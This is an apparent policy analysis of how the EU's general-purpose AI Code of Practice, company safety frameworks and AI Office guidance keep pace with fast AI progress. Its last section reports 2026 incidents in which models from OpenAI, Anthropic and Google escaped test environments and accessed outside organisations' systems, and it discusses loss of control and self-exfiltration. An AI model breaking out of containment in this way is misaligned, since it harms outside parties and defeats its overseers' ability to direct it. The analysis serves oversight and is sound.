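The EU has already fully revised one voluntary code for technology companies, the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, which contained commitments by online platforms and advertisers. According to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, critics objected that the 2018 code lacked enforcement mechanisms. A strengthened version followed in 2022, and the EU later made it a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. That law requires the largest platforms to pay for annual independent audits, which also cover the commitments they have made in such codes.

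Companies will sometimes sign a stricter text, as they did with the strengthened code in 2022. The Digital Services Act was probably one of their reasons, because the EU was then completing it and platforms could expect legal duties on the same subject whether or not they signed.

It also shows the limits of a voluntary revision. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, notes that X, formerly Twitter, pulled out of the strengthened code. The EU could no longer hold X to the code's commitments, but X still had to obey the Digital Services Act. A provider that rejected an update to the general-purpose AI code would be in a similar position under Article 55.

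The general-purpose AI code has a legal advantage over the disinformation code, which had to wait years for a law behind it. The AI Act was already in force when drafting of the AI code began, so the AI Office can point to existing duties and fines when it proposes an update. The precedent is less encouraging on speed, because the disinformation code took four years to reach its second version. On that schedule, the AI code would get its second version in 2029, about twelve doublings after the first.

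### Replacement by a harmonised standard

Under the Act, providers may rely on the code only "until a harmonised standard is published". No standard for general-purpose models has been requested yet, so a replacement is still years away.

If "published" meant publication by the standards bodies, providers could no longer rely on the code for a period before a new standard gave them any presumption of conformity. With the same delay as for EN 18286, that gap would last about 11 weeks. It makes more sense to count from the Commission's citation of the standard in the Official Journal, and the Commission could say so in its guidance before the question becomes urgent.

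A standard might also cover only part of the code. For example, JTC 21 could finish a standard on model evaluation while none existed for copyright, and providers would then still need the code for copyright.

The two texts are likely to influence each other in the meantime. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the code is expected to form the basis of future standards for general-purpose AI, and under paragraph 8, the AI Office is to adapt the code as standards emerge. If JTC 21 started from the unrevised 2025 text, it could copy outdated test methods into a standard, which takes longer to change. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that a regularly updated code may work better than a standard that is hard to keep current.

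That is a good argument for keeping test methods in the code, but it is weaker for process duties such as Measure 8.1, for which companies would benefit from a presumption of conformity. The Commission could limit its first request for standards to these duties. It would also have to make clear that a standard on one subject ends reliance on the code for that subject only, because on a strict reading of the Act, even a narrow standard might displace the whole code.

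## Company safety frameworks that must be updated between revisions

The general-purpose AI code leaves much of its fast-changing content to two documents that companies write and keep current. A signatory's Safety and Security Framework describes how it handles systemic risk across its models, and a Model Report applies that approach to one of them. A company can change either document without a revision to the code, which lets it adapt its safeguards to new capabilities within weeks but also lets it weaken them.

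### What a framework must contain

Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a signatory's framework to describe how the signatory assesses and limits systemic risk, who is responsible, and how it will update the framework. The signatory must finish its internal approval at least two weeks before it places the model on the market.

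For each of the four risks named in the code, the company must also define measurable tiers of model capability and outline the safeguards each tier requires. Under Measure 4.1, at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. If a new model reaches the top tier, the company must therefore define a higher one, even though the code has not changed.

The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made with other companies. It must explain its assumptions, which is useful because such forecasts can fail quickly, as Cotra's January forecast did within weeks.

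Full evaluations are too slow to run constantly, so the framework also sets points that trigger lighter tests, which can be automated and need not meet the code's full evaluation rules. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or the model's access to a new tool.

Suppose a company's framework puts a model in the second tier for cyber risk if it can break into a well-defended test network without human help, and the company expects to reach that tier in early 2028. It runs automated tests whenever the computation used to train its next model has doubled. In June 2027, the model comes close to the second tier in one of these tests. The company then has to assess the model more thoroughly, and it has good reason to reassess its framework at once, because it planned its safeguards for slower progress.

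### When companies must update

Measure 1.3 requires a framework assessment every 12 months, counted from the model's release, or sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework is no longer adequate or that it is failing to follow it. The measure gives three examples of such grounds:

- The company is about to change how it develops models in a way that could make the risk unacceptable.
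- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that the risk is already unacceptable.
- A model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, or its safeguards have become less effective, or either is likely to happen.

The assessment covers whether the framework suits the models and whether the company has followed it. To judge whether the framework suits the models, the company must consider how it expects to develop and sell models over the next 12 months. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the company needs to plan for models that can handle tasks eight times as long.

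The company must then update the framework without undue delay. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office does not have to approve the new version before the company uses it.

Model Reports have a shorter cycle. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, states in Measure 7.6 that a company must update a report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Grounds can include more training, new tools, more computation per answer or an incident. They can also include the meeting of a condition that the company listed in the report, because Measure 7.2 requires it to state in advance what would undermine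 its case.

New knowledge about testing is also a reason to revisit a company's report. For example, if a company had relied on METR's tasks to argue that its model was safe, METR's May 2026 warning about measurements above 16 hours would have been such a reason.

The code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for most updates. But a company that deliberately changes a model must complete the new risk assessment and the report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due for release in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The AI Office may let a company that acts in good faith deliver a report up to 15 business days late, provided the company immediately sends an interim version with the main safety case.

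These intervals are much shorter than those for standards or the code. If a company spends one month on each assessment and publishes a framework every 12 months, the revision lag is 13 months, or a little over three doublings at the current pace. For a Model Report renewed every six months after a month of testing, the lag is seven months, or less than two doublings. That is close to the best result in the earlier comparison of procedures, and the company doesn't need a committee or ballot.

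### Who decides what "state of the art" means

The code requires the framework and the model evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. Testing an agent on tasks that take a person eight hours might have been enough in July 2025, but not in November 2026, when much longer tasks existed.

The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. A company therefore can't defend a weak evaluation just by showing that its competitors run the same one.

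Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations, and under the glossary a company can sometimes meet that standard by following best practice. If most large developers dropped a mitigation, the minimum required of everyone could therefore fall. This risk is limited because the signatories recognise that they will often have to match the state of the art.

The company first decides what these requirements mean for its own model. Under Measure 10.1, it must record why it chose a method, and the AI Office can ask to see that record. The AI Office can also publish guidance, which signatories have agreed to take into account when they interpret the chapter, but the Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

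Companies may learn they were wrong only after a release, because the chapter doesn't make anyone responsible for keeping a list of current methods. A list would make the duty clearer, but someone would have to update it every few months.

### Anthropic's policy since 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, is a good example of how a company uses this freedom, because Anthropic publishes a changelog with each version. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the policy the first framework of its kind and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

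In version 2.0 of its safety policy, from October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also began running comprehensive evaluations every six months instead of every three, because it found that the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve their methods.

The table lists the versions since then, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on Williams and Freund's comparison for version 3.0. "AI R&D" means AI research and development.

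| Version and date | Tightened, added or clarified | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes; AI R&D threshold split into two levels | Promise to define the next safety level's evaluations in advance |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | – | Protection against sophisticated insiders as part of the third security level |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, external review in some cases | Implied commitment to pause, the lower AI R&D threshold, unilateral commitment to stronger future security |
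| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI R&D threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | – |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | More power for an oversight trust to request external reviews and approve reviewers | – |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, revised rules on reports between cycles | Unclear from the changelog |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Duty to disclose that a public report contains redactions | Full reports guaranteed to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance; reports may leave out the last 30 days |

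Anthropic published the five versions of 2026 within 134 days. No standards body or code discussed so far has issued revisions nearly as quickly. But several of the changes were small, and the largest one reduced what Anthropic had promised.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Security strong enough to prevent model theft by well-resourced state attackers moved to the second list, but Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place.

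Anthropic's AI R&D threshold has changed repeatedly. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, but it wrote on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had done so (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, based on AI doubling the pace of progress. Version 3.1 clarified what doubling meant. Version 3.4 added that the threshold does not apply if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

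These details now matter because METR's October 2026 estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is close to the doubling that the threshold specifies. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic would also have to find that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration and that it was likely to continue.

In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives a reason for the changes that would apply to any fixed threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish, so a company can rewrite its policy in a month and still lack the evidence to know what to put in it.

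Anthropic probably does not rely on its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the EU code. It describes the policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Version 3.0 of the policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, all of which the code requires signatories to assess. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear risks, biological threats and loss of control. Anyone checking Anthropic's compliance with the code should therefore ask for that framework and its changelog first.

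In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute still listed version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. That version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its practices align with the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

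### Updating downwards

The main objection to leaving these details to companies is that they can lower their standards as quickly as they raise them. Measure 1.3 requires companies to explain each change, but it doesn't forbid a weaker version, and the AI Office sees the new text only after the company has approved it.

OpenAI's provision is a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals' models already pose the same risk and its own would add little. This reasoning can be sound for one company on one occasion. But if five companies use it in turn, each can point to the others, and together they may accept a level of risk that none of them would have accepted at the start.

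Anthropic's clause has broadened over time. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Since version 3.0, marginal risk has been part of the normal procedure. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and proceeds partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of proceeding, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's separate oversight body, must approve the report.

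The code's strongest response is Measure 4.2, which allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The measure makes no exception for what competitors do. If the risks are not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. Anthropic has signed the code, so it still has this duty even though its own policy no longer includes the pause commitment.

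The company writes the criteria for what risk is acceptable. It must justify them and include a safety margin, but a determined company could still try to write them in terms of marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what would exist anyway. The code refers to risks "stemming from the model", and a lawyer might argue that a risk that would exist without the model does not stem from it.

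Commitment 6, however, weighs against reading a general marginal-risk exception into Measure 4.2. It exempts a model from the security requirements if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because thieves would gain little from stealing the weaker model. It also suggests that the drafters spelled out a comparison with other models where they wanted to allow one. The AI Office could settle the question in its guidance.

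The AI Office is also much better placed than the public to notice a downgrade. It receives the full framework, while companies only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a new version weakens a safeguard, the AI Office can find the change in the changelog and ask the company, under threat of a fine, why the framework is still state of the art.

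In its defence, Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Williams and Freund agree that this is a real problem. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but came to think it was better to admit the limits of a commitment than to keep one the company would not follow.

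They are still seriously concerned that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with external review compulsory only in narrow circumstances. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company announced in October 2026 that it had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months before the target date. The goal was to match or beat outside testers, but Anthropic made that comparison itself.

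Events since then suggest that a company can slow down without a binding promise. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

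These steps go beyond what version 3.4 of the policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls them voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic writes them into its policy, it can end them without publishing a new version or explaining the change in the changelog.

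## Guidance from the AI Office and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office can change what is expected of every signatory at once by explaining how it interprets the code. Signatories accepted such guidance in advance under a recital of the Safety and Security chapter, so they do not need to sign again.

The Transparency chapter is more cautious. Under its recitals, as reproduced in *Code of Practice*, Zacherl's (2025) unofficial online copy, signatories should take Commission guidelines into account when they modify an existing model. They also recognise that they may need to consider technological developments when they supply information, but "without exceeding the Commitments" in the chapter.

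Those words describe well what guidance can do in general. It can change what a company must do to meet a commitment, but it can't create a new commitment. For example, the AI Office could explain that a state-of-the-art test of an AI agent now needs tasks that take a person several days. It couldn't use guidance to make companies publish their full Model Reports, because they have committed only to publishing summaries where necessary.

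In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter asked the AI Office to provide guidance "on an ongoing basis", in addition to formal reviews.

### The guidelines of July 2025

The most formal guidance so far is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act rather than the code. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission opened a consultation in April 2025 with a "Preliminary Approach" instead of a full draft. The Commission published the final text on 18 July, eight days after the code came out.

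The amount of training compute suggested for treating a model as general-purpose rose tenfold in those three months. The consultation paper proposed about 10^22 floating-point operations, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), while the final guidelines use 10^23 as an indicative figure. The change didn't require a committee vote or companies' signatures, but the figure only reflects how the Commission interprets a definition. Guidance cannot change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, which is set in the Act.

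Orrick expected the guidelines to evolve with the technology. By early December 2026, more than 16 months after publication, the Commission did not appear to have issued a new version.

### How the Signatory Taskforce works

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, and the European Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum. The AI Act gives the Taskforce no role, so it cannot amend the code or bind a company that disagrees with the others. It is useful mainly because companies can hear the AI Office's view of a measure before they have to defend their own reading in an investigation.

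Taskforce members don't all need the same help. Besides the largest developers, the signatories include Pleias, Bria AI and Black Forest Labs, for which copyright is probably more pressing than loss of control. Meta has signed no chapter, so it has no say in the Taskforce.

The Taskforce met on 30 January, 13 March, 27 March and 17 July 2026. No later meeting appears to have been announced by early December, 20 weeks after the July meeting. Members have worked on two longer projects: a pool of risk forecasts and a set of scenarios for harmful manipulation.

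In July, the AI Office explained how usage data from released models can support monitoring and risk assessment. It also told companies to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. The copyright discussion covered what signatories must tell rightsholders about their web crawlers, the programs that collect training data. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* adds that rightsholders should be able to receive automatic notifications when this information changes.

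Views given in a meeting reach companies quickly but are hard to rely on, because a company that wasn't there has only a short summary and a court would have no reasoning to examine. The AI Office published two longer texts in October, on external evaluators and on Commitment 8, but neither expands on the subjects in the July summaries.

### Pooling companies' forecasts

Under Measure 1.1, companies already forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers. The Taskforce plans to collect these forecasts, perhaps twice a year, and pool them. CADE's summaries of the July meeting don't mention the plan, so it is hard to tell how far the Taskforce has got with it.

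The AI Office can pool the companies' forecasts only if they all answer the same question. At present each company defines its own risk tiers, so the second tier for cyber risk at one company may be the third at another. The AI Office would have to define a few capabilities in common terms, such as breaking into a well-defended test network without human help, and ask every company for the probability that a model will have each one by a given date.

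It would also have to be clear about whose model it means. If five companies each see a 20% chance that their own models will reach that capability within a year, the average forecast is 20%. But if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them gets there is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 67%

The companies use similar methods and hardware, so they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure probably lies between 20% and 67%. The arrival date of the first such model matters most for public safety, so averaging forecasts about companies' own models would make the danger look more distant than it is.

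Two rounds a year may also be too few. A forecast would be up to six months old before the next one replaced it, and six months is one and a half doublings at the current pace. Companies could send corrections between rounds when a test result surprises them.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because forecasts can reveal release plans, which competitors generally shouldn't share with one another. If three companies took part and the AI Office published the average, each could subtract its own number and work out the average of the other two. Rounded ranges would reveal less. Companies may also be tempted to name late dates to attract fewer questions. The AI Office could compare past forecasts with what happened, but with two rounds a year it would take a while to learn which companies consistently forecast dates that were too late.

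Even rough forecasts would help the AI Office decide when to start revising the code. The last full revision took about nine months, so the office has to start well before a new capability arrives. If the pooled forecasts showed a substantial chance of that capability within nine months, waiting for the scheduled review would be hard to justify.

### Scenarios for harmful manipulation

Under Commitment 2 of the code, each signatory must also develop scenarios for every systemic risk it identifies. Of the four risks named in the code, harmful manipulation is probably the hardest to test. A cyberattack test ends when the model breaks in or fails, but people change their minds for many reasons, often slowly. A company also can't ethically harm its test subjects to find out whether its model can harm people.

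A scenario makes the risk more concrete by specifying who uses the model, whom it could influence, for how long and with what result. For example, a companion app might talk to a user every day for six months and gradually persuade them to hand over their savings. In another scenario, an agent might study an official's past decisions and then give them false advice. These scenarios need different tests, and a short conversation with a volunteer would be a poor test of either.

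If several companies used the same scenarios, the AI Office could compare their results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

A shared list may lead companies to stop looking for anything that isn't on it. Scenarios written with chatbots in mind could miss a team of agents running thousands of social media accounts. The Scientific Panel has begun to plan its own work on harmful manipulation, and the AI Office could ask it to look for gaps in the list before companies start to rely on it.

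### The report on Commitment 8

Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, what resources they have and how the company promotes a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's report on it, dated 28 October 2026, shows how interpretation can add detail to a short text.

The report interprets Measure 8.1 by the usual legal methods, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the measure's purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be interpreted so that it works in practice. It compares the result with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a list of what to do first under each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

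The report's legal authority is modest. The EU's publications catalogue lists the Commission department that contains the AI Office as the author and describes the contents as legal analysis and practical recommendations. The Commission approved the content of the July 2025 guidelines in a Communication, but the catalogue lists no similar approval for the report. The report therefore seems to rank below the guidelines, which are not binding either.

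A company might even argue that a study of this kind isn't "guidance" in the sense of the recital. Ignoring the checklist would still be unwise, because it shows what the department that supervises the company considers a sound reading. A company with different arrangements should be able to explain why they work equally well. The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that it will use the checklist in its own assessments.

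### How long guidance takes

The record so far is short. The Commission's requests for views on its guidelines and on the requirements for external evaluators have public dates. Commitment 8 has no such date, so the table counts from the code's publication, which gives an upper limit on the time taken.

| Guidance | Start | Published | Time taken | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on general-purpose AI models | April 2025, consultation | 18 July 2025 | About 3 months | Less than 1 |
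| Requirements for external evaluators | 12 June 2026, call for experts | 21 October 2026 | 131 days | 1.1 |
| Report on Commitment 8 | 10 July 2025, code published | 28 October 2026 | 475 days | 3.9 |

The evaluator requirements are the clearest example of these steps. The European Commission published its call on 12 June and gave applicants nine days to respond. At a workshop on 15 July, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts asked for clarifications, including how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in a written report published 98 days later, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

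But the code had required qualified, independent evaluators since its publication in July 2025, and the AI Office did not call for experts until 337 days later. Companies waited 468 days after publication for the report. Most of the delay came before the drafting, so the AI Office could save more time by choosing its subjects earlier than by writing faster.

Guidance isn't always quicker to write than an amendment to the code. On an optimistic estimate, a revision limited to test methods would take 102 days, about a month less than the evaluator requirements took. Once written, though, guidance doesn't need anyone's signature, and the AI Office can easily replace it. The AI Office described the October report as its "current views", which may change as the field develops.

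The next subject is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for a long period with access similar to an employee's. On 27 November 2026 the European Commission asked for proposals and announced a workshop for January 2027. The workshop will cover whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, how long they should stay, and when the company may redact their findings. If the AI Office again takes 98 days to write up the results, it will publish them in April or early May.

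### When interpretation becomes a new duty

Embedded evaluation will also test how far guidance can go. The code already requires external evaluators with adequate access. The AI Office could reasonably conclude that, for some risks, adequate access now means several months inside the company. But if the Office told every provider of a model with systemic risk to admit a permanent team, a provider could object that it never agreed to this and that the Act doesn't require it.

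The AI Office has a stronger legal basis for guidance that describes current methods. Article 55 already requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so guidance that a particular test has become too easy adds no duty. A company that disagreed would have to dispute the evidence about the test.

According to GovAI's work on biological risk, companies have evaluated their models mostly for ordinary public release and less consistently for trusted access programmes, which may give selected users a version with fewer restrictions. The AI Office could explain that a risk assessment is incomplete if it leaves those users out. A compulsory reporting form would make the results easier to compare, but it would also be easier to challenge.

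A company usually can't ask the EU courts to annul guidance that isn't binding. It can wait for a fine and then argue that the Commission misread the Act. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines on providers of general-purpose AI models. Few companies will want to risk a fine to challenge the guidance, so they will probably follow most of it long before a judge has considered it.

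Following guidance doesn't guarantee that a company is safe from enforcement either, because guidance on how to read the code can hardly offer more certainty than the code does.

The Commission's published guidelines give companies some protection. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 judgment on fines for a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. Formal guidelines can therefore restrict the Commission more than they restrict companies, which may be one reason the AI Office prefers to call some of its texts current views.

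### Writing guidance with the companies it addresses

The Taskforce gives the AI Office quick access to people who know what a test costs and whether it works. It also gives the companies a regular chance to argue for interpretations of the code that suit them, while civil society groups, which helped draft the code, are not members.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that companies partly set themselves. Companies decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing how to make them. The AI Office could begin with guidance, such as a standard list of questions for companies to answer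 when they document an evaluation.

The AI Office can also get advice from people who don't work for the signatories. Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity and can propose their own topics. The Advisory Forum brings together commercial and non-commercial interests. According to the European Commission, it elected a co-chair for each side in November: Catarina Nunes Santos of the analytics company Starkdata and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

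These bodies can balance the Taskforce only if they see its work in time. The Forum held its first two meetings on 19 June and 16 November 2026, so a position agreed with companies in July could have been in use for four months before the Forum discussed it. The AI Office could send both bodies a written draft after each Taskforce meeting and publish the final version with its reasons.

Outside experts can have interests too. The AI Office reasonably chose the participants in its July workshop partly for their experience evaluating models, but some of them may want to be hired under the scoring system they helped to improve. Academics and evaluators from other safety-critical industries would have less to gain from the result.

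### The limits of staffing

The AI Office has to divide its staff between guidance and enforcement. If six signatories each had two models that needed an updated Model Report every six months, the office would receive 24 updates a year, or about one every two weeks, in addition to the reports on new models. It must also follow up incidents and requests for information. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Submissions to all three could reveal where the code is failing, but staff have to read them.

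The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and its workshops bring in expertise it would otherwise have to hire. Outside experts can comment on a proposal, but AI Office staff still have to write it, answer objections and apply the result to individual companies.

The safety chapter has ten commitments. If the AI Office took 131 days to write guidance on each, it would need more than three and a half years to cover them in sequence. With three under way at once, it would need about 17 months, and by the end the first texts would be roughly a year old, or three doublings at the current pace. The AI Office will therefore have to prioritize. The checklist for Commitment 8 could last for years, so staff time would next be better spent on evaluation methods.

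## How the 2025 code handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that a model had reached real outside systems during testing. All three had signed the general-purpose AI code, whose text had not changed since July 2025. The incidents are therefore a good test of whether broad wording can take the place of a revision.

### The incidents

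In the earliest known case, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers made it public on 11 September and alleged that the agents had attempted an attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports OpenAI's account that the agents carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information. OpenAI could not confirm the alleged attack.

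The best-known incident followed in July. During an internal test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and told the AI Office (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

Anthropic's case was public by the end of July. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one of the company's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Google's account in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the model had treated the access as part of the test.

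| Company | Date | Effect outside the company | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Agents used the RubyGems registry; an attempted attack is disputed | None by 18 September |
| OpenAI | Known by September 2026 | Agents used a German-language website as a discussion forum | None by 18 September |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Part of Hugging Face's infrastructure compromised | Yes |
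| Anthropic | Public by 31 July 2026 | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Unclear |
| Google | Public on 18 September 2026 | Access to three companies' systems | Unclear |

### Loss of control as a named risk

The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's systems fits this definition, because its developers did not direct it there. The three abilities are alternatives, so losing one should be enough, even if a company objects that its engineers could still have shut the model down. Google has a better objection, because its model apparently treated its actions as part of the assigned task, but the code lists "misalignment with human intent" among the causes of loss of control.

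The entry on cyber offence fits these incidents less well. It covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and mostly describes help for malicious people, but nobody outside the company had asked for an attack.

The 2025 drafters therefore identified the risk. The AI Office can ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether any of the scenarios they had to develop for it involved a model attacking outsiders from inside a test. The answer isn't public. A company that had no such scenario in May might call the event unforeseeable, but that excuse became much weaker after the Hugging Face incident.

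The code is less complete on how to contain a model during a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter, signatories must use sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk of "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, out of secure storage. A sandbox could keep the weights safe and still let the model reach another company's systems.

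The code's rules on evaluation can make this problem worse. Thoroughly eliciting a model's capabilities can mean giving it more tools and fewer safeguards, which makes the test more dangerous. The accompanying security rule mentions only risks to the model's own security.

Measure 5.1, which requires "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout the model lifecycle, probably fills the gap. The AI Office could argue that cutting a cyberattack test off from the internet is an obvious mitigation. But a company would have to infer this from a general duty, because none of the measure's eight examples mentions keeping a test away from other people's systems.

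### Models still in testing

The main dispute is whether these duties apply before a model is on the market. The code's first recital covers development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and under the glossary, "use" includes use by the signatory itself.

The European Commission reads the Act just as broadly. It told Soares that providers' duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, all the companies had duties during the tests.

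But the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report that this exemption made enforcement unclear in the case of the Hugging Face breach. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. Gori added that experts disagree on how the AI Office can use its powers over an unreleased model.

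Under Article 2(8) of the Act, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. Hugging Face's systems were real, but they were involved only because OpenAI's planned laboratory test went wrong, so a court might not accept that the test fits this definition.

People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This would shift attention from the test to the company's duty to manage its risks. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far.

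The code's broad wording cannot resolve this dispute. The Commission says the code creates no obligations beyond the Act, so if the Act exempts a test, the recital on development cannot justify a fine for it.

The Act can still cover such incidents indirectly. Under Measure 7.6, an incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can require a signatory to update its Model Report on a model already on sale, and can also be a reason to reassess the signatory's framework. Before putting the tested model on the market, the company must complete a full risk assessment, and it would struggle to justify leaving out a breach the model had caused.

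These routes take time, though. A full assessment and a Model Report are not due until release, so the AI Office may know little about an unreleased model when something goes wrong.

### Which incidents companies had to report

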